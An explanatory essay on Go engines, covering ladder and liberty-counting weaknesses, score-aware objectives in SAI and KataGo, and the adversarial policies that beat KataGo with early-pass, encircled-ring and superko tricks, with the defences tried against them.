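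Leela Zero has a similar weakness in counting liberties. It usually handles small strings well but can fail to detect that a large, sprawling one is in atari. A correct general procedure would follow the whole string and count each empty neighbour once. The errors suggest that the network instead relies on many heuristics that nearly always give the right answer but fail in rare shapes, where training did little to correct them.

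The network may estimate how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, rather than count the group's liberties. Players care more about this number in a fight, and it can differ from the liberty count. For example, if one of a group's two liberties is an eye, and the opponent must make a preparatory move before filling the other, the capture takes three moves. A network that has learned to estimate this number could play very well without reliably counting liberties.

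Giving the network liberty counts as an input appears to remove its blind spots on large strings, but it does little for ladders, where the strings are small until the chase is well under way. To read a ladder, the network has to relate stones that are far apart with empty space between them.

### Ladder inputs in KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes how Wu restored this kind of help in KataGo. Ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the results to the network with the board position. Three input grids mark stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, one for the current turn and one for each of the two previous turns. A fourth marks moves that would catch an opposing string in a ladder. Three others mark stones with one, two or three liberties.

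Go players had argued over whether such a check would be worth the computing time. In MikeKyle's thread, Fairbairn said the program would need the check only after an atari, so it would rarely slow the engine. Tryss, another player, objected that the check would have to run for every atari in the search, and that the engine might not become stronger with the same thinking time.

In one shorter training run, Wu removed all the game-specific inputs and two small rules that help the engine finish games. After about two days, this version was rated 1,168 Elo and the normal one 1,329, which means the normal version would win about 72% of their games. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

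These figures don't show how much the ladder inputs contributed, because Wu removed them together with the liberty counts, information about permanently safe areas and some details of komi. They also measure playing strength early in training, not the number of ladder mistakes. A run that removed only the four ladder grids and was tested on the ELF OpenGo positions would be more informative.

Sigaty's position gives a more direct but much smaller comparison. He tried it on a 15-block KataGo network, far smaller than the largest Leela Zero networks. KataGo handled the position correctly in 252 visits, only three of which went to Leela Zero's mistaken answer. KataGo differs from Leela Zero in other ways, including a reward that takes account of the score, so this one position can't show that the ladder inputs made the difference. But the 2016 AlphaGo had ladder inputs with a pure win-or-loss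 reward, so an engine doesn't need a score objective to benefit from them.

The inputs have a drawback in a few unusual positions, where a player should chase a stone through a broken ladder because the chasing stones will help to capture another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol once played a famous game of this kind. An engine with inputs showing that the ladder fails is less likely to search the chase than an engine without them. Ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more common, so the inputs are still useful.

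### Changing the architecture

A network can also get better at ladders without being given their results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues replaced some convolutional blocks with Transformer blocks. In these blocks, each point on the board can draw information directly from every other point, so the network can connect a distant stone to the ladder in one step.

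One study compared two ten-block networks, one entirely convolutional and one with three Transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, so a blind spot shared by both sides in self-play could not explain any difference between them. The study then froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict, from the network's internal calculations, whether the defender in a ladder would escape. If the network had learned nothing useful about ladders, this output should predict poorly.

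On 166,500 ladders that neither output had trained on, the convolutional network was right 59.15% of the time and the mixed one 80.01%. Half the ladders worked and half failed, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The test counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so the score may slightly understate what the convolutional network had learned. Its 21 convolutional layers could connect any two points on the board, so its poor result supports the view that a network needs more than this reach to judge ladders correctly.

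The mixed network was also the stronger player, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks at five seconds a move, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Since both networks had the same training targets, the improvement in ladders came from the architecture, as one would expect if ladder blindness is a capability gap.

The mixed network still got one ladder in five wrong, and most open AlphaZero-type engines have used convolutions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as an example of such programs' imperfections. It also mentions attacks on KataGo, which misjudged large encircled groups despite its ladder and liberty inputs.

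## Engines trained to value the score: SAI and KataGo

Programmers reduced ladder blindness by changing an engine's inputs or architecture without changing its objective. If slack moves, which give points away, come from the objective, then changing only the objective so that the engine also values the score should reduce them, even if the engine gets no stronger. Two open-source engines, SAI and KataGo, allow a test of this. Both keep winning as the main goal and add the score in a limited way, because the obvious alternative, maximising the expected margin, works badly.

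### Why expected margin is a poor target

In Chen's example of the greedy move, this target made the program lose one game in five that it could have won, but the proportion can be much higher. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, while another wins by 40 points with probability 0.4 and loses by 10 points with probability 0.6. The expected margins are 0.5 points and 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10 points, so the engine takes the second move and loses three games in five instead of none.

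A perfect player would never have to choose between winning and maximizing the score. Go involves no chance, so under best play every move leads to one definite score, and the move with the highest score wins whenever a win is possible. In theory, an engine could therefore learn to win by learning to maximize its score. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) describe the belief that this fails in practice as folklore and set out to test it.

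They trained a version of Leela Zero on the final score, using a 9×9 board and the same training procedure that had produced SAI from wins and losses. They then played 207 matches of 20 games each between networks from the two projects. From 200,000 training games onward, the score-trained engine was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI at the same stage. At that gap, it would be expected to win about one game in 5,600 (10^(1500/400)). It also stopped improving early. A larger network, introduced after 900,000 games, made no relevant difference over the next 400,000.

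The engine learned to play properly, but a strong amateur who studied its games found that it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning. SAI's developers had designed the procedure for win-or-loss training, so other settings might have narrowed the gap, although 1,500 points is a lot to make up.

In a revised version of the paper, Pasqualini and colleagues offer an explanation. An imperfect player can't tell exactly what score a move leads to, so Go is like a game of chance to them. A player who wants to win should avoid uncertainty when ahead and seek it when behind, but the expected margin doesn't account for uncertainty.

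For example, suppose a player expects to lose by 5 points and the final score follows a normal distribution. The player wins 16% of the time if the standard deviation is 5 points and 31% of the time if it is 10. If the player expects to win by 5 points instead, the larger standard deviation lowers the winrate from 84% to 69%. In both cases, an engine that maximises expected margin values the position with the larger standard deviation and the one with the smaller equally.

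### How SAI models the winrate

SAI's network doesn't output a single winrate. It outputs two numbers, α and β, which give the winrate for any komi. The simplified formula in the discussion of AlphaGo's slack moves combined α and komi into a single lead. In full, the model is

winrate(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the expected difference in points on the board, from the point of view of the player to move. The term k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black, and x is an imaginary bonus. As before, β measures how settled the score is. Morandin and colleagues estimate it can be as low as about 0.01 for a very weak player at the start of a full-sized game.

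If Black expects to finish 12 points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5, Black's lead is 4.5 points. With a β of 0.5, Black's winrate is 90%. Setting x to −10 gives Black's chance of winning by more than 10 points, which is 6%.

Training such a network is harder than training an ordinary one, because one game result can't determine two parameters. A winrate of 90% could mean a lead of 4.5 points with a β of 0.5, or a lead of 22.5 points with a β of 0.1. Morandin and colleagues rejected the idea of solving this by playing each game to the end and scoring it under many values of komi. That method gives no estimate of β, and the final scores would be reliable only if both sides had fought for every point, which players who care only about winning don't do.

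SAI's developers used branched games instead. SAI plays a game against itself with komi close to the normal value. It then looks for positions where it estimated that one side was well ahead, perhaps by 15 points. From some of these it starts a second game, with komi changed by that amount to make the position even. The side that was ahead should usually win the original game, but should win the branched game only about half the time. Together, the two results show where the winrate curve crosses 50% and how steeply it rises.

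Changing komi only after a lead has appeared also keeps the games natural, since a game that started from an empty board with a 30-point komi would teach the network very little about normal play. In the 9×9 training, Morandin and colleagues gave each position a 2% chance of starting a branch, and branches made up a third of the training games. The network learned to estimate both parameters in positions that had never started a branch.

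The target in all these games is still a win or a loss at that game's komi, so SAI never learns directly from the margin. The score affects its play through two settings, λ and μ, which its operator can change without retraining the network.

These settings, λ and μ, make SAI average the winrate over a range of imaginary handicaps. Each sets one end of the range. A value of 0 puts that end at the real komi, a value of 1 puts it at the handicap that would make the current position even, and values in between put it where the winrate is part of the way to 50%. If both are 0, SAI is an ordinary winrate engine. If both are 1, it treats every position as even and tries to win every point.

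Suppose SAI is 10.5 points ahead late in a game and β is 2. One move keeps the whole lead and another reduces it to 4.5 points. At the real komi, both moves have a winrate above 99.98%, so a small search error could easily reverse their order. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, SAI averages over all handicaps from 0 to 10.5 points, which gives the first move a value of 0.97 and the second 0.43.

SAI chooses the range at the start of each search and keeps it fixed. If it chose a new range for every position in the search, a variation in which it blundered away its lead would receive a bonus to make the position even again, and the blunder would seem less serious.

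When SAI is behind, the range consists of bonuses instead of handicaps. As with dynamic komi, the danger is that SAI will choose a move that would win only with points it doesn't have.

### What SAI gained from aiming at the score

The first tests used a 7×7 board, on which strong professionals have tentatively worked out perfect play. SAI's opening moves matched the ones they believe are best. Morandin and colleagues report that the estimated score in finished or nearly finished positions was usually within half a point of the actual score. Raising λ made SAI more likely to find the best move in a winning position where the final score was still undecided.

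The 9×9 tests measured how much aiming at the score reduced SAI's wins. Three strong SAI networks played against copies of themselves and against a much weaker network, with 1,000 visits a move. The table gives the average results for the strong networks as White. Except in the first row, the score setting was active only while SAI estimated its winrate at above 50%.

| λ | μ | Wins against a copy | Average winning margin | Wins against the weak network | Average winning margin |
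|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The networks and the number of visits are the same in every row, so the differences come from the objective used in the search. Against the weak network, a λ of 0.5 more than doubled the average margin without reducing the number of wins. Searching with the ordinary winrate objective had therefore given up about 10 points a game without winning more often, because that objective does not count the margin.

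Against a copy of itself, SAI nearly doubled its margin with the same setting but lost five more games in every hundred. Giving up some points under the ordinary objective must have made its wins safer, so prudence was also involved. When the score setting became active only above a 70% winrate, the average margin was still 16.5 points, and wins fell by only 3 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

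These averages include only the games SAI won. A setting that turned narrow wins into losses would raise the average without improving any move. This can't explain the result against the weak network at a λ of 0.5, because the number of wins didn't fall. A more serious problem is that a larger margin doesn't always mean fewer slack moves. A 36-point win on an 81-point board usually requires capturing a large group, so the higher settings must also have made SAI attack more.

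Aiming at the score hurt SAI much more when it was behind. Its networks estimated fair komi on this board at 7 points, so with a komi of 7.5 Black starts slightly behind. Under the ordinary objective, Black won 30% of its games against a copy of itself. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, it won 11.5% when the setting was always active and 29.3% when the setting was active only above a 50% winrate. Nearly all the damage therefore came from positions in which SAI's evaluation added imaginary points in its own favor. *New networks Leela Zero, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence*, a forum thread about the engine, advises users to set both λ and μ to 0 against an opponent of equal strength.

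Against a weaker opponent, the imaginary bonus sometimes helped. In one test, the weak network received two handicap stones and the strong network got about 6 points in return. Two of the three strong networks each won less than 5% of these games under the ordinary objective. A λ of 0.5 raised their win rates to 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network didn't improve, a λ of 1 brought no further gain, and the results with other large handicaps were mixed.

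### Handicap games and a blind count of slack moves

In May 2019, SAI won all three of its 9×9 games against Hayashi Kozo, a 6-dan professional. It then played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength. SAI won the first game on even terms and the next two while conceding 2 and 4 points. It lost the fourth as White, conceding 6 points, and won the fifth as Black with the same handicap.

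The developers set both λ and μ to 0 for all these games because they wanted SAI to win. The handicap wins therefore didn't depend on SAI aiming for a large margin. SAI probably won them because it had trained at many values of komi, which allowed it to estimate its real chances under each handicap.

SAI was designed to avoid slack moves, but it apparently played them when its developers set it to maximise the winrate. Morandin and colleagues found that its moves seemed suboptimal from move 20 onwards in the first game against Oh, which it won by only 2.5 points. They took its later handicap wins as indirect confirmation that it could have won that game by more. They also suspected slack play after move 27 of the first game against Hayashi.

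The most direct evidence is a blind comparison with Leela Zero. AlphaGo wasn't available, so Morandin and colleagues used a very strong 9×9 Leela Zero network. It won all 200 games it played as White against SAI's weak network. One of SAI's strong networks, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. The team drew 20 won games at random from each set, mixed them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, then estimated the final scores and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

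They found no suboptimal moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games, but in only 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. Yet Leela Zero was much stronger, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI. If suboptimal moves came from a lack of skill, SAI should have played more of them.

Twenty games per engine is a small sample, and strong amateurs can miss mistakes by engines that are better than they are. The two engines also had different networks and training, but the earlier tests help to rule out those differences as the main explanation for the margins. Under the ordinary winrate objective, SAI's strong networks beat the same weak opponent by an average of 7.5 points as White, close to Leela Zero's 6.3. With λ at 1 throughout the game, the same networks won by 16.6, so changing the objective is enough to produce the gap in margins. A blind count of SAI's slack moves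 with λ at 0 would have tested whether the objective also explains the difference in slack moves.

All these results come from small boards. On the SAI project page, the developers describe the 9×9 version as superhuman but warn that on 19×19 it will be "quite weak for many months". They also added ladder inputs and training for large handicaps, so even a strong full-board version would differ from Leela Zero in several ways. The main evidence for full-sized games comes from KataGo.

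### KataGo's score utility

KataGo's network predicts the winrate and also the mean and spread of the final score. Its search maximises the sum of two utilities, one for winning and one for the score. Wu defines them in terms of the final margin x:

win utility = +1 for a win, −1 for a loss

score utility = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The number b is the width of the board, 19 for a full-sized game. The weight c, which determines how much the score matters, was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that. The centre x₀ is the mean score the network predicts for the current position, and KataGo resets it at the start of each search.

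The arctangent curve is steepest at the centre and flattens on both sides. With c at 0.4, the score utility stays between −0.4 and 0.4. Any win is therefore worth at least 0.6 in total and any loss at most −0.6, so no number of points can make a certain loss better than a certain win.

In the middle of a game, KataGo doesn't know the final margin. It treats the margin as normally distributed, with the mean μ and variance σ² that the network predicts, and averages the score utility over all possible results:

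expected score utility = ∫ score utility(x) · N(x; μ, σ²) dx

The program looks up an approximate value in a precomputed table. It calculates the expected win utility as 2p − 1, where p is the network's winrate.

The formula can be applied to the prudent trade from the discussion of AlphaGo, where one move kept a 12.5-point lead with a winrate of 0.985 and another kept a 1.5-point lead with a winrate of 0.990. Suppose c is 0.4 and KataGo's search starts with a predicted lead of 12.5 points, so x₀ is 12.5.

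The first move has an expected win utility of 2 × 0.985 − 1 = 0.970. Its expected score is at the centre of the symmetrical curve, so the possible gains and losses cancel and its score utility is 0. Its total utility is 0.970.

The second move has a winrate of 0.990, so its win utility is 0.980. Its expected score is 11 points below the centre. Such a high winrate with such a small lead means the score is almost settled, so the spread hardly matters. The score utility is about 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(−11/19) = −0.134, which gives a total of 0.846.

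Unlike AlphaGo, which would take the smaller lead, KataGo keeps the larger one. KataGo would choose the second move only if its winrate were almost 7 percentage points higher than the first move's, which is impossible when the first is already at 98.5%.

Near the centre of the curve, with the score nearly settled, one point is worth about two thirds of a percentage point of winrate to KataGo. When the final score is still uncertain by about 20 points, the curve is flatter on average, and a point is worth only about 0.4 percentage points. Both figures are far above the 0.01% in uPWarrior's proposal, which used points only to break near-ties in winrate.

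So KataGo's objective discourages playing safe as well as indifference to the score. At a winrate of 98%, perfect safety would add only two percentage points, and KataGo should give up at most about 3 points of a settled lead to gain them. If its winrates are accurate, it will sometimes lose a game by refusing to give up more, although the extra points are also a buffer against misjudgments.

### Why the curve flattens

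The win utility alone is enough to prevent the gamble described at the start of this section. If x₀ is 0.5, the certain half-point win has a total utility of 1. The gamble has a win utility of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and a score utility of about 0.04, for a total of −0.16.

The shape of the curve matters more when the engine will win either way. Suppose KataGo leads by 10.5 points and considers a move with a 10% chance of gaining 100 points and a 90% chance of losing 5. KataGo wins the game in both cases, so the win utility is the same as for a quiet move. The move gains 5.5 points on average, so an engine with a linear score utility would play it.

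On KataGo's curve, the 100-point gain adds 0.35 and the 5-point loss subtracts 0.066. The expected change is 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.066, or about −0.02, so KataGo plays the quiet move. The 100-point gain is 20 times as large as the 5-point loss but worth only about five times as much. Wu chose this kind of curve to reward likely, simple gains near the predicted score without making the engine pursue large but improbable ones. It also keeps the engine from giving up too much to avoid an unlikely large loss.

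If the curve's centre, x₀, were always 0, the original problem would return. An engine with a 60-point lead would be on a part of the curve only an eleventh as steep as the middle, so it would again lose little by giving up points. KataGo instead centres the curve on the predicted score, so the next few points always matter, whether it is far ahead or far behind.

### Strength and endgame play

Wu added the score utility to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. He doesn't claim it makes the engine stronger in even games. An engine that uses it can still be very strong, since KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final network with 1,600 playouts a move.

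In one shorter training run, Wu removed the network's predictions of the score and of who would own each point on the board. After about two days, this version had an Elo rating of 1,139, compared with 1,329 for the normal one, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu's experiments don't measure how the score utility affects strength.

The predictions help because they give the network more information about each result. If a network misjudges a corner and loses, an ownership target identifies the corner as the cause, while a win-or-loss target doesn't. An engine can benefit from the predictions without valuing points. The experiment shows that predicting the score helps KataGo learn, but it doesn't show whether trying to increase the score also helps.

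The score utility also makes it more useful to continue games that one side has almost certainly lost. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo plays every training game to the end, although it searches less and records fewer positions once the result is nearly certain. Wu writes that these positions still have some value for learning because players can gain or lose points in them.

*Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, says that KataGo can find strong moves from a large disadvantage, as in handicap games, because it also optimises for score. It says that ELF and other engines trained like AlphaZero do this poorly. KataGo also trained on some handicap games and on a range of komi values, so the score objective may not fully explain its strength in these positions.

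There is less evidence about its endgames. In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) write that engines with score estimates and variable komi have fixed the slack moves AlphaGo was famous for. But they later say that most engines still choose moves by winrate and begin to play slack moves when the winrate reaches roughly 98%.

They use this habit to look for cheating in online games. In one game, White's moves were almost perfect until move 86, when the winrate reached 98%. After that, White played less efficiently, but the winrate didn't fall. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think White was probably copying an engine, but they have no proof and don't identify the engine, so we can't tell from this game whether KataGo has the same habit.

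They also played KataGo against itself from positions with a balanced, whole-number komi, with a person choosing each move after long analysis. These games reliably ended in draws. The draws suggest that KataGo's score estimates are stable, but the games are a poor test for slack moves. In a drawn position, losing a single point means losing the game, so an engine trained only to win would also have favored moves that kept every point.

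A comparison between KataGo and Leela Zero would have the opposite problem, because too many things differ. KataGo has ladder and liberty inputs, varied komi in training, and extra layers that summarise the whole board. Wu suggests such layers could help a network prefer simple moves when it is ahead and complicated ones when it is behind, as strong players do. Any of these differences could change how KataGo plays with a lead, even without a score utility.

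A cleaner test would run the same KataGo network with c at 0.4 and again with c at 0, and measure how many points it gives up in each case after its winrate passes 98%. Even this might underestimate the effect of the objective. KataGo's policy network learned from searches that included score in their objective, so its priors would probably still favour higher-scoring moves when several moves were certain to win. SAI's experiments largely avoid this problem because most of its training games used a λ of 0 or 0.1.

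## How weak opponents beat KataGo

KataGo can lose to some programs that play worse than most human amateurs, despite its score objective and ladder inputs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes two programs trained only to beat KataGo. One got KataGo to pass too early, and the other captured a large group that KataGo had misjudged.

### Training an opponent for one engine

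Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than by self-play, and the attackers learned only from their own moves. The attackers' networks started from random weights and had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network they faced.

The attackers also searched differently from an ordinary MCTS engine, which uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. That would work badly between two such different players, so whenever it was KataGo's turn in the search tree, the attacker ran KataGo's policy network and drew a reply from its probabilities. This requires access to the network's output but not its weights. The prediction is accurate if KataGo plays without search, and gets worse as KataGo searches more. A much slower version runs a full KataGo search at each of these turns.

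An attacker that started as a random network would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. The team therefore trained it first against older, weaker KataGo networks and moved to the next one whenever the attacker was winning more than half its games. For the second attack, they then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits a move.

They estimate that the strongest network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human above about 128 visits. The attackers won these shares of their games against it:

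| KataGo's visits per move | Early-pass attack | Encircled-group attack |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 88% | – |
| 16 | 8% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The early-pass attacker needed the slower search to get its results at 8 and 16 visits. With the ordinary search, it won only 15% of games at 8 visits. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits are based on 50 games each.

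Training the early-pass attacker took about 20 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The encircled-group attacker took 2,223 days, or 14%, but an earlier version with about half that training already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Neither attacker is good at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the early-pass attacker by more than 250 points, according to the project's *Human games* page. He beat the encircled-group attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. That attacker also played over 2,300 games on KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have made it lose some games, but the team doubt that a better model of them would have helped much.

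### Passing too early

The early-pass attacker takes one corner and leaves scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Human players would call those stones dead and give KataGo nearly all the points. KataGo passes, the attacker passes, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones remain on the board, so KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around them. The attacker's corner contains no KataGo stones and counts in full.

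In 250 test games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its estimated winrate was always above 99.5%. It predicted an average win of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several participants objected that KataGo had lost only on a technicality. They argued that it would have won under any rules that people use, and that it had probably learned to play by those rules. If so, KataGo lost because the match rules differed from its training rules, not because it made a mistake.

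One of the researchers behind the paper replied that the games used rules on which KataGo had trained. KataGo learns many rule sets, and its network receives the current one as an input. Its version of Tromp-Taylor excuses a player from capturing some dead stones, but only inside territory that the opponent could not take even if the owner passed every turn. KataGo's territory in these games did not qualify, so it lost under its training rules too. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass sooner against humans. A Go player who had blamed the scoring system then withdrew the claim.

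Scoring the final positions under both sets of rules therefore excludes a simple mismatch, but the critics may still have been partly right about the cause. Another participant pointed out that the positions closely resemble ones KataGo would have won in training, and that it may rarely have met the exceptions. A network can receive the correct rules as input and still fail to use them in positions where they seldom mattered during training.

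A perfect player would not have passed, so KataGo's pass was a failure of capability. A little search fixes this, because KataGo then examines what happens if both sides pass and finds that it loses. The attacker could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and few people run it with less search than that.

Giving more weight to the points margin would probably not have helped, although one participant suggested that it would have led the engine to capture the dead stones before passing. Capturing them gains nothing under rules that remove dead stones. Under rules that leave them on the board, KataGo was about to lose the game, so a simple win-or-loss reward already gave it a reason to capture them.

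Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no useful moves left outside its own safe territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the change created a new weakness in seki, a standoff where whichever side plays first loses its stones. In one such position, KataGo would normally pass and win by 8.5 points, but the modified version had to play and lost by 25.5. The team discovered this weakness when another attacker learned to set up these positions.

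### The encircled group

The second attack came from training against the modified KataGo, but it works equally well against the original. In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker played White and opened so badly that KataGo's winrate passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring.

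From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until just before move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move. The team think someone who had played for only a few months might have found it, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

In these games, KataGo's estimated winrate usually stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often falls only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate was similarly slow to fall in game 4 against Lee Sedol, but the correct reply is much easier for people to find in the KataGo games.

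This is clearly a capability gap by the perfect-player test, because KataGo turns a won game into a lost one. The mistake also loses a lot of points. In six games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo played without search and lost to the attacker by between 106.5 and 137.5 points. Both parts of KataGo's objective strongly favored saving the ring.

More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker at 1,600 visits a move, and went back to KataGo's last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight. But after training against deeper search, the attacker set longer traps, and the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The team then chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits a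 move. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

In these positions, a Go expert can show that KataGo has a winning move, so the perfect-player test gives a firm answer. The search test doesn't, and anyone who relied on it alone might wrongly blame the objective, because a thousandfold increase in search had changed nothing.

### Why the network misjudges a ring

Wu gave the leading explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network passes information only one point per layer, so it might count a large group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass four to the west.

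Counting liberties by passing running totals along a group works if the group branches but never closes, because every total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the totals can keep going around, adding the same liberties again each time. A ring with six liberties might then look as if it had 12 or 18, and the network would rate it as safe.

A correct method is harder to learn because it has to keep track of which stones it has already counted. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so training did little to teach the network such a method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

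The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wu found that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of boards. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone, which moved the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. The network's activations also differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26, and later training on rings changed the same channels.

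The results of these experiments would fit any method that fails on rings, so they don't show that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Leela Zero's errors with large strings suggest that such networks may not count liberties consistently. KataGo's inputs only mark strings with three or fewer liberties, and by the time a ring has so few, it may be too late to save it.

### Other engines and human attackers

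Without further training, the encircled-group attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both set to play at a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Wu also tried Leela Zero, ELF and another engine, MiniGo, on test positions, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and that both had great trouble with such groups. The new attacker was the first program to aim for them deliberately.

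Leela Zero and ELF have no score objective, yet they make the same mistake as KataGo, which is good evidence that the score objective isn't responsible. All three engines use self-play training and a convolutional network, and either could be the cause.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that the team didn't run and that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, lost a game to KataGo despite receiving two stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and other players have since used the method against ELF, SAI and the Chinese engine FineArt.

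The objective might still affect how often an engine fails to defend a ring. Midway through its training, the attacker used a related trick that beat strong KataGo networks but worked less and less well against a very early one. The early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do. Wang and colleagues think these moves sometimes saved the large group by accident.

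KataGo's score utility discourages moves that give up points, while a pure winrate engine has no reason to avoid them if its estimated winrate stays near 100%. Running the same KataGo network against the attacker with and without the score utility would show whether this difference affects the attack. The network would misjudge the ring in both cases, but KataGo might save the ring by luck more often in one of them.

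### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings that he had selected by hand from the attacker's games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against a new KataGo network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as the original attack. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, but its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

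In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: Wu's added positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They trained new attackers against each. The table also includes a result from their summary, *Beyond the Board*, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
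|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
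| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two, and then needs to retake one. But retaking it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. The capture also revives one of the attacker's dead groups. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but, as with early passing, it doesn't use the rule information properly. Its raw predictions don't change when the superko rule does. Search corrects this error more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

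In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that built larger, longer rings, and it beat the May 2024 network in more than half their games.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against that attacker at 256 visits, and it kept its resistance to earlier ones. The next attacker usually won again by changing the ring's size, its position or the group inside it. To a human, these changes are small and don't make the ring harder to defend.

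Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo safe. Nine rounds of training made attacks more difficult. The new attacker in the table, which started without access to the versions from the earlier rounds, could not reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits.

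For the third defence, the team trained a Go engine with a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the vulnerability. They estimate that the engine plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the new engine at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won most of its games even at 65,536 visits.

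So Wu's explanation can't depend entirely on convolution, though a transformer might learn a similar shortcut for counting liberties. Ju and colleagues found that their network with both kinds of block was more resistant than a convolutional one, with what they call the attack probability falling from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games from the original attack. Changing the architecture therefore seems to affect how serious the weakness is, but it didn't remove the weakness in either experiment.

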